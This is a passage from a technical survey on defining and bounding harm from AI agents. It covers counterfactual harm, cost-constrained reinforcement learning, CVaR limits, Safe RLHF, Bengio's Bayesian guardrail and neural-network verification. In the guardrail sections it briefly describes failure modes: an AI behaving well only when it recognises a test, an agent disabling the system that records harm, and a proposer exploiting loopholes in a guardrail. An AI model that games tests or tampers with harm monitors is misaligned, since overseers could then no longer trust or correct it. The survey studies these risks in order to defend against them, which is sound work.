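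Neither definition works well for people who would not otherwise exist. Suppose software at a fertility clinic selects one of two embryos, and the resulting child has a painful genetic condition but a life worth living, with utility 0.6 against a default of 0.8. If the software had selected the other embryo, this child would never have existed. If non-existence has utility 0, no alternative was better for the child, so the child is not harmed under either definition. If non-existence has no defined utility, neither formula can be evaluated.

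The bare threshold does count this as harm, since 0.6 is below 0.8. So does the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's account, which counts causing someone pain, disease or disability as harm without comparing the outcome with an alternative. Richens and colleagues object that accounts of this kind miss some harms, such as when a thief takes half of a lottery jackpot and the winner is still rich. A designer who wants to cover the embryo case might do better with a rule about the action, such as never selecting an embryo with the condition when one without it is available.

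### Whether any account of harm succeeds

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that attempts to define harm have failed. The most widely discussed account compares how someone fares with how they would otherwise have fared. He thought it faced seemingly fatal counterexamples, and he considered pre-emption and failure to benefit especially serious. No other account had won acceptance either. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions.

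Beckers and colleagues reply that the older accounts relied on causation without defining it. They argue that a causal model with actual causation handles pre-emption, and that the default handles failure to benefit. Richens and colleagues reply that "was this harmful?" is an incomplete question, like "was this treatment effective?", because answering either one requires knowing what to compare the action or treatment with.

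Both replies give up something Bradley wanted, because each definition depends on whether Robin is entitled to golf clubs, which is a moral question. The definitions can still be used for verification, since a proof can take any input that somebody fixes in advance. But the proof then shows only that the agent does no harm relative to that baseline, and it gives anyone who rejects the baseline no reason to accept that the agent is harmless. Engineers who write rules such as "no payment without confirmation" are in effect following Bradley's advice.

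### Utility has no natural scale

Even with an agreed definition of harm, someone has to supply the utilities. Decision theorists usually derive them from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose a tenant is indifferent between paying the rent late for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of paying on time and a 40% chance of eviction. Then the utility of paying late is 60% of the way from the utility of eviction to the utility of paying on time. Her choices determine such proportions but not a zero point or a unit, so adding 10 to all her utilities, or doubling them all, still represents the same preferences.

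In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which puts late payment at 0.6. But the numbers then depend on which outcomes the model includes. Suppose an engineer adds homelessness as the worst outcome, with eviction halfway between homelessness and payment on time. Eviction moves from 0 to 0.5, and late payment from 0.6 to 0.8. If the threshold d is 0.7, late payment moves from below it to above it, although nothing about the tenant has changed.

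The engineer can avoid this by tying the threshold to an outcome, such as "as good as paying three days late", and recalculating d whenever the scale changes, which here would move d from 0.7 to 0.85. But the amount of harm still has no fixed unit, since the harm of the same late payment falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A harm limit of 0.08 would forbid that payment on the old scale and permit it on the new one.

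It is also unclear whose utility function to use. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's, but suggest that a parent's might be more suitable for judging whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child.

Comparing utilities between people is harder still. The tenant's and landlord's choices reveal how each ranks their own outcomes, but not whether a loss of 0.1 to the tenant matters as much as the same loss to the landlord. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes is equally important for everyone. That might be a reasonable moral position, but no measurement supports it.

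### Adding up harm across people

An agent whose actions affect many people needs a rule for combining their harms. The simplest rule is to add them up, but this requires comparing harms between people, and preferences don't provide that comparison. Even with such a comparison, if a death counts as 1 and a moderate headache as one millionth, five million headaches outweigh four deaths. Giving headaches a smaller value only raises the number needed. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose examples Beckers and colleagues discuss, claims that most people would regard one premature death as worse than any number of headaches. Adding up harms can't produce that result if a headache has any positive value.

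Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when a group bears far more than its share of the harm. The modeller lists the groups in advance and may include every set of up to five people. The penalty applies if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population average by more than a chosen margin. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that gives millions of people headaches ranks above one that kills one person. But if every available policy exceeds the margin for some group, they all incur the penalty, and the decision again depends on total harm.

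They also argue that a suitable default prevents some of the worst results of adding up harms. Their example is a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and save five patients with his organs. They say that if the default is everyone's current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This holds only if "current state" includes the patients' decline towards death. If the default is instead that the patients stay alive in their present condition, their deaths fall below it, and an operation would have prevented them. Leaving Billy alone then meets the definition's conditions for harming all five, and adding up the harms favours killing him.

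The alternative to adding up everyone's utility is to set a limit for each person, such as "never harm anyone by more than a small amount". This stops other people's gains from outweighing a serious harm to Billy, but it can forbid nearly every action. Suppose the tenant has £500 and owes £400 to each of two creditors, who are both entitled to expect full payment. Paying one leaves the other short, splitting the money leaves both short, and paying neither leaves both with nothing. Every option harms somebody, because each creditor could have been paid in full. A new road or a vaccination programme raises the same problem, as a few people will be worse off than they could have been. A designer can relax the limit by allowing a small chance of harm, but the chance of harming someone grows with the number of people and actions.

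### Measuring impact instead of welfare

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on human utility by limiting how much an agent changes the world. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they are from a baseline state. In a simplified version, the penalty is the fraction of all states that were reachable from the baseline but no longer are. Suppose a computer has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, a file exists in five of them, and nobody can restore the file once it is deleted. If the agent deletes the file, only the five states without it remain reachable, so the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5.

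Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* in 2019. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue each goal, compared with doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring resources or influence its task doesn't require. "Utility" here refers to the auxiliary goals, not to anybody's welfare.

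These measures still need a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes it shouldn't interfere with, such as a person eating their lunch. If it is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. But doing nothing can also be harmful, as in the example of Bob's car.

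Measuring impact without utility can also miss how much a change matters to people. When all states count equally, deleting the only copy of a family's photographs can incur the same penalty as deleting a log file. A lie that ruins someone's week may hardly change which states the agent can reach. A proof that impact stays below a limit would therefore be about the agent's power to change things, and only indirectly about people.

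### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

Legislators face the same problem of defining harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, according to Beckers and colleagues, and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and sets numerical thresholds instead. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

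People who disagree about utility can still agree on whether more than 50 people died. The statute also needs no default utility, because death, injury and damage are changes for the worse by their ordinary meaning. It still depends on causation, because somebody has to judge whether the model "materially contributed". The statute is simple partly because it leaves things out. Fifty-one deaths in one incident meet the threshold, but the same deaths in 51 separate incidents do not, and neither does any amount of fear, humiliation or lost opportunity.

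SB 53 uses this threshold to decide which risks large developers must assess and publish plans for. The threshold does not make smaller harms legal. A separate duty to report incidents applies after a single death or injury if a developer has lost control of a model. The 50-person figure was not written to be used as a specification for an agent.

### What a verifier would need

To check that an agent never harms anyone, under either definition, a verifier needs a causal model, a utility function for each person and an agreed baseline.

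The causal model has to cover what would have happened as well as what does happen, and experiments cannot fully determine what would have happened. In a perfect trial of Treatment 2, 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive. These rates are compatible with any counterfactual harm from 0 to 20%, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Treatment 1 has the same survival rates and therefore the same range. Richens and colleagues get 0 for Treatment 1 and 10% for Treatment 2 by making assumptions about how the drugs work, including that an allergy to Treatment 2 is independent of the ability to survive untreated.

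*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) discusses this limitation and contrasts counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which concerns a population's utility instead of individual outcomes. If utility is survival, trials can measure interventionist harm, but both treatments look equally harmless by that measure.

Watching the agent does not fill the gap. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions. They conclude that its behaviour gives only upper and lower bounds on the harm it expects to cause. (Their formula, as printed, uses the probability of a good outcome under the agent's decision where it needs the probability of a bad one. With that correction it gives the same range of 0 to 20% for the two treatments.)

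The utility functions must cover everyone the agent's actions can affect, on a scale that allows the comparisons the rule makes. The baseline must specify a default utility or default action, the alternatives open to the agent and, for path-specific harm, which effects to leave out. All of this must be settled before the proof starts, because adding one option can reverse a verdict, as in the example of Bob's car.

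Computation is a further obstacle. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm under their definition is likely to take time exponential in the number of variables. They don't expect this to matter much in practice, because most models of interest are small and the everyday test of causation, which needs much less computation, often suffices. Richens and colleagues answer that even their model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so a program cannot go through them all. Both groups discuss single decisions, but a verifier has to cover every state the agent might reach.

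In narrow tasks, all the inputs can be available. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that suggests a set of possible labels, for instance for an image, to a human expert. The utility is whether the expert's answer is right, and the baseline is the answer the expert would have given alone, so harm occurs only when the expert would have been right without help. Under stated assumptions, data on experts' answers are enough to estimate or bound the average harm and keep it below a level the user chooses. By contrast, a single rent payment by the bill-paying agent already involves a tenant, a landlord and any other creditors, each with their own utility and idea of what they are entitled to.

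## Limiting expected harm or the probability of harm

Even if everyone affected agrees on what counts as harm, the bill-paying agent cannot predict with certainty whether an urgent bill will arrive the day after it pays the rent. A rule that forbids any chance of harm would stop almost every payment, so a designer has to decide how much risk to allow. The designer can limit the average amount of harm, its probability or the harm in the worst cases, and an agent that meets one of these limits can badly fail another.

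### A limit on the average

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to the states, actions, probabilities and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process. As Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define it, the agent's policy should

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over everything that might happen, t counts the steps, and the limit applies from every starting state. The designer sets a limit on harm and doesn't have to say how much reward would make up for it.

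Many training algorithms turn the limit d back into a penalty. They maximize reward − λ × (cost − d), raising λ while the average cost is above d and lowering it while the cost is below. Training finds the weight λ, whereas in the harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues the designer chooses the weight by hand.

The discount factor γ can weaken the limit. If γ is 0.99, a harm of 1,000 that occurs at step 500 counts as only 6.6. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) stresses that the limit must also be on the same scale as the cost, because many benchmark tasks set the limit as an undiscounted total per episode (one complete run of a task). If each step costs at most 1, an episode of 1,000 steps can cost 1,000 undiscounted, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total can never exceed 100. An engineer who copies an undiscounted limit of 100 into the discounted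 formula has therefore written a rule that the agent cannot break.

### What the average hides

Suppose the limit on expected harm is d = 1. A policy that causes a harm of 1 in every run meets this limit, and so does a policy that causes a harm of 1,000 once in 1,000 runs. If a late fee counts as a harm of 1 and an eviction as a harm of 1,000, few tenants would consider the two policies equally safe.

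Training can even push an agent towards the second policy. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and a dangerous action has a reward of 11 and a cost of 1,000. Under d = 1, the best policy takes the dangerous action with probability 1 in 1,000, the highest probability that keeps the expected cost within the limit.

One alternative is to limit the probability that the total cost C exceeds some level ℓ, for example P(C > ℓ) ≤ 2%. In finance this is a limit on *value at risk*. It does not depend on how far the cost exceeds ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, the policy that always costs 1 violates the limit, but the one that costs 1,000 once in 1,000 runs meets it.

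*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the cost over the worst fraction ε of runs. The formula that Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use is

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε.

The best η is the cost at which the worst fraction ε of runs begins. For the policy that costs 1,000 once in 1,000 runs and ε = 1%, η is 0 and the CVaR is 1/0.01 = 100. A policy whose CVaR is at most ℓ also satisfies P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

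The table adds a third policy, which causes a cost of a million once in a million runs.

| | 1 in every run | 1,000 once in 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 once in 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Under a CVaR limit of 50, the second policy is acceptable if ε is 5% but not if ε is 1%. CVaR does not distinguish the second and third policies until ε falls below 0.1%, because it averages over the tail and so obscures harms that are rare within it. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to choose ε with the rarest harm that matters in mind.

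Checking a limit with a small ε takes many runs. With ε = 1%, only about 10 of every 1,000 runs fall in the tail, and simple sampling discards the rest, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate from N runs grows in proportion to 1/(εN), so an ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many runs for the same precision.

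### How small risks add up

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 actions is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

To keep this chance below 1%, the risk per action must be about one in a million. Widely used language models take far more actions than that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that a model queried billions of times a day will produce even very rare behaviours. It proposes estimating their probability by *importance sampling*. The tester alters the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common and samples from this unsafe version. The tester then weights each output by how much less likely the original model is to produce it.

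The probability of any harm depends heavily on whether the risks of different actions are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent has a flaw which makes every one of its actions harmful. The risk of each action is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of harms in 10,000 actions is still 1. But the chance of any harm is now only 0.01%, and if any action is harmful, all 10,000 are. The two agents are equally good under a limit on the expected number of harms. The flawed agent does better under a limit on the probability of any harm, while the other does better under a CVaR limit with a small enough ε.

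A designer who doesn't know how the risks are related can add up their probabilities. The probability of at least one harm is never more than that sum, whether or not the harms are independent.

### Per action, per episode or per lifetime

Suppose the bill-payer makes 100 payments a day for 100 days. Each day, one unusual payment has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and the other 99 carry no risk.

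- A limit of 0.01% per payment forbids every unusual payment.
- A limit of 1% per day allows one each day, which adds up to a 39% chance of at least one harm in 100 days.
- A limit of 1% over the agent's lifetime allows two unusual payments in total.

If instead every payment carries a 0.01% risk, the per-payment limit allows all 10,000, which gives the 63% chance of harm. The lifetime limit allows only 100, so the agent would have to stop after one day.

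A limit per episode also depends on what counts as an episode. If a developer splits one long job into ten episodes, the total allowance is ten times larger. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets a designer set limits on stretches of an episode as well, so that an agent cannot use up its allowance in one burst.

An agent can obey a lifetime limit by keeping a running total, as it does for the daily limit of £500. If b is the risk it has already taken and q is an upper bound on the risk of the proposed action, it may take the action only if b + q ≤ 1%. If an agent runs indefinitely and the risks of its actions are independent, any fixed risk per action, however small, eventually makes harm almost certain. A lifetime limit forces the risks taken by an agent that runs indefinitely to shrink towards zero.

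### Whether trained agents kept to their limits

All of these limits can serve as training objectives, but training towards a limit doesn't guarantee that the finished agent meets it. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven methods on eight simulated robot tasks, such as reaching goals while avoiding hazards, each at three levels of difficulty and with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

| Method | Share of tasks within the limit | Tasks (of 24) with the highest reward among safe policies |
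|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (adjusts λ) | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| Cost as a fixed negative reward | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 |
| No limit | 12% | 2 |

The method that kept to the limit most often usually earned less reward than the other methods. Sauté includes the remaining safety budget in the state given to the policy, but it trains the policy to respect the budget and doesn't block actions that would exceed it. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

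"Within the limit" is also a weaker claim than the definition of the constrained process suggests. The definition requires the limit to hold from every starting state, but Tomilin and colleagues averaged the cost over 128 test episodes. A policy with a cost of 3,000 in one episode and none in the others would have averaged 23.4 and counted as safe.

Tangri and Calliess tested a limit on probability that allowed the total cost to exceed ℓ in at most 2% of runs. They trained each method 30 times in each of three simulated environments and measured how often the total cost exceeded ℓ during the second half of training. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established method, had violation rates of 3% to 6%. The rates for two methods based on CVaR ranged from 1.5% to 35%, although any policy that met their CVaR limit would also have met the 2% limit. Tangri and Calliess's own method, Canary, had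 rates of 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% in the three environments.

Canary relies on Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for ℓ above μ.

For the policy that causes harm of 1,000 once in 1,000 runs, μ = 1 and σ² = 999. With ℓ = 1,000, the bound is exactly 0.001, the true probability. For most other distributions, the bound is well above the true probability, so enforcing it restricts the policy more than necessary and reduces reward. In an environment where a four-legged robot has to save its battery, Canary earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for Constrained Policy Optimization and 1,321 with no limit.

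In two of the three environments, every Canary run ended up breaking the stricter inequality that it was trained to satisfy. The violation rate still averaged less than 2% because the inequality is so cautious. These results are good measurements, but they aren't a proof. Assuming a normal distribution, as engineers often do, would have put the battery-saving robot's violation rate about two million times too low.

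### Cost limits in language-model training

Training a language model under a cost limit is a simpler problem, since one response is a whole episode. In Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), people compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. One network learns a reward r from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost c from the harmfulness comparisons. Ideally, every response would have a cost below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a problem with this requirement is hard to solve with neural networks, so developers relax it to a limit d on the average cost. Training then maximizes r − λ(c − d), adjusting λ along the way, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out.

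To find out whether a model meets its limit, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test on data kept back from training. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains towards a deliberately stricter limit, then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". They prove that the chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, if the sample average is normally distributed and prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as in the test. (As printed, the algorithm compares the cost with zero, so for a limit other than zero one must first subtract the limit.)

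With δ = 10%, none of 30 trials released an unsafe model. This puts the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is barely enough to support the claim. In another experiment, with one trial per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on held-out data but failed at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

A cost of −9 is hard to interpret because HC-RLHF learns costs only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which determine only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but would turn a model that meets the limit into one that breaks it. The original Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, which gives zero some meaning as the boundary between them.

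The HC-RLHF guarantee also covers only the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, and can give extra weight to the high-cost tail, as in its CVaR version. Under the cost model used in training, 97% of the CVaR version's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version reduced the tail but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, another language model judged the CVaR version's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

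Newer methods let the user decide after training how cautious the model should be. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes a risk level as input. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against harm during text generation.

### Bounding the probability of harm when the world model is uncertain

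The running-total test needs an upper bound q on the risk of each action, but an agent that learns about its environment doesn't know the true probabilities. A probabilistic shield also blocks actions that are too risky, but it normally requires a known model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues derive an upper bound on the risk from several competing world models, which they call theories. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio presents this approach as a supplement to tests before release, since an AI might recognize that it is being tested and behave well.

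Harm is a binary event H, and each theory τ assigns H a probability for a proposed action. The agent starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates it as data D arrive. The *posterior* P(τ | D) is proportional to the prior weight times the probability τ assigns to D. Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
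| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The products sum to about 0.051, which is the average probability of harm. If the limit is 0.1, a check based on the average accepts the action. Bengio and colleagues instead use the *cautious theory*, the one with the largest product. Here it is theory 3, so the bound is 0.9 and their check rejects the action.

Their first result assumes that the data are *i.i.d.*, meaning independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the true theory τ* is on the list with a positive prior weight, its posterior eventually exceeds that of every other theory. From then on, the cautious theory τ̃ gives at least the true probability of harm. To see why, write h(τ) for the probability of harm under τ. Then

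P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*).

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

The bound can fail before that point. Suppose four new observations arrive, each with probability 0.8 under theories 1 and 2 and 0.4 under theory 3. The product for theory 3 falls by a factor of 16 relative to the others, theory 2 becomes the cautious theory, and the bound drops from 0.9 to 0.02. If theory 3 is true, these four observations had only a 2.6% chance of occurring, but the check now accepts an action that will probably cause harm.

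An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its observations depend on its actions and its policy changes as it learns. The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption. Its bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in a selected set. With the theories ranked from highest posterior to lowest, the set contains each theory whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time step and for every action. The proof shows that when the data come from the true theory, the probability that that theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

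With α = 0.1, theory 3 drops out because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1, and the bound is 0.02. But if the three theories started with equal prior weights, α = 0.1 guarantees this bound only with a probability of slightly under 70%. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.0167, which keeps theory 3 and raises the bound to 0.9. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With δ = 0.05, that gives 0.045/0.0167 = 2.7 here, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

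### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a game with ten possible actions, each described by ten features that are 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, and every reward includes random noise. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so actions that tend to earn more reward are also more dangerous. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough to calculate every posterior exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps and compared several guardrails, which reject any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit.

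One guardrail used the true probabilities, which no real system would have. It almost eliminated deaths when the limit was low, but deaths were common when the limit was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues explain that the risk accumulates, so a 0.1 risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying. Even with a perfect bound on each action, the designer therefore still has to choose a limit that suits the length of the run.

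The performance of the guardrail based on the second result depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything and earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected little and usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail is very cautious. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the cautious bound balances safety and reward better than the average does.

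### What the bound depends on

The true theory must be on the list with a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and two wrong theories between which the posterior swings forever. Suppose that heads is the harmful outcome, and that the theories give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and start out equally likely. Whenever tails leads by two or more, the cautious theory is the one that says 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 while the true probability of harm is 0.5. This happens infinitely often, so more data doesn't fix it.

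An unsigned forum draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, directs its main criticism at this assumption. It argues that nobody can check the assumption independently, because checking that the list of theories includes a correct one for an open-ended environment amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that the guarantee has no approximate version for cases where the assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues say that if the true theory is missing, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to it when the data are i.i.d. But "closest" refers to predicting the data, and such a theory can still be badly wrong about harm, so the criticism seems right for open-ended environments. It has less force in narrow ones such as the bandit game, where the true list is certain to be among the 1,024 candidates because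 the game draws it from them. The draft also objects that the proofs require a countable set of theories, but this matters less because any set of theories that programs can express is countable.

The first bound requires an unknown amount of data, which can be very large when theories differ only about rare events. Suppose harm occurs once in 10,000 observations and a rival theory predicts twice that rate. It then takes about 150,000 observations, on average, to shift the odds by a factor of 100 towards the true theory.

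Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

1. Limiting overcaution, since some simple theory may fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.
2. Estimating the posterior, which is impossible to compute exactly for realistic sets of theories. They propose training a neural network to approximate it.
3. Finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action as the agent proposes it.
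4. Working with partial theories, because a complete theory of the world is too large to compute with.
5. Turning a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that has a probability.
6. Correcting for errors in the learned estimates, including loopholes that the agent proposing the actions may have learned to exploit.

Bengio is optimistic about the second problem, because more computing power brings the estimates closer to the true posterior, so the guardrail could improve as AI systems grow. But that posterior covers only the theories on the list, and more computing power doesn't add a missing one. An approximation that gives the true theory too little weight can also remove it from the set that the second bound relies on.

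The fifth problem, also discussed in the previous section, is specifying harm. The method doesn't require a developer to define harm, but it does require data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. They also warn that a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the system *records* harm predict the same data as long as the recording works. No amount of such data can separate the two theories, and under the second, disabling the recorder looks like a way to prevent harm. If α is small enough, the second bound very probably keeps both theories until the recorder first fails. The guardrail can then block the agent from tampering with the recorder, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

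## Proving a property of one decision by a neural network

A guardrail checks actions one at a time, as the agent proposes them. If the policy is a neural network whose weights have stopped changing, a developer can sometimes check a whole region of inputs before deployment. Let f be the network, X the set of inputs to cover and Y the set of unsafe outputs. The claim to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) is not in Y.

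This is an open-loop property. For the robot with the laser scanner, X contains every set of readings within the noise limit, and Y contains every output that scores "forward" highest.

The ranges computed earlier for the robot's scores are an example of an *over-approximation*, a set R that contains every output the network can produce on X. The network is safe on X if R and Y have no point in common, but an overlap is inconclusive because R may also contain outputs the network cannot produce on X.

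Marzari and colleagues, in their formal definition of this approach, report a violation exactly when R lies entirely inside Y, which means that every input in X is unsafe. "No violation" in this sense does not prove safety, because a network that is unsafe on half of X would also get that result.

### Three methods on a small network

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well consist of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is *active* when its input z is positive. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

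h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y ≤ 3, or better, that y ≤ 2.5.

*Interval arithmetic* passes ranges through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 4. The upper bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same x₂. The unit h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1, so they cannot both equal 2 at once.

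*Linear relaxation* keeps track of that dependence. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which joins the two ends of its graph. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

*Splitting* treats each combination of active units as a separate case. If both units are active, y = 2x₁. If only one is, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, y = 0. None of these can exceed 2, and y equals 2 at, for example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

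| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 3 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | No | No |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Splitting on active units | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Both properties are true, so each "No" reflects a weakness of the method, not of the network. The property y ≤ 1.5 is false, so no sound method could prove it. The relaxed bound x₁ + 2 still helps find a counterexample. It is largest at x₁ = 1, and running the network at any point with x₁ = 1 gives 2, which exceeds 1.5.

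### Constraint solving

Another way to prove y ≤ 2.5 is to ask a general-purpose solver for an input with y > 2.5 and have it show that none exists. For this, the developer writes each unit as a set of inequalities with a switch a that is 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

These force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver searches over the switches. If a switch may also take a fractional value, the greatest possible h becomes z/2 + 1, the line from the linear relaxation. A solver can therefore compute the relaxed bound first and fix switches at 0 or 1 only where it has to.

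Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early solver specialized for ReLUs, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It first treats a unit's input and output as unrelated variables, then repairs pairs that don't fit the ReLU. It splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice.

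The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Better hardware accounts for some of this progress. A proof about one piece of advice does not show whether the aircraft stay apart over time, which is a closed-loop property.

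A file in the competition's format, VNN-LIB, describes counterexamples, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means the property holds. This is easy to get backwards. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the unsafe outputs, but in their robot example their condition, that left or right outscores forward, describes the safe ones. A verifier given that condition would report correct behavior as a counterexample.

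### Bound propagation with branch and bound

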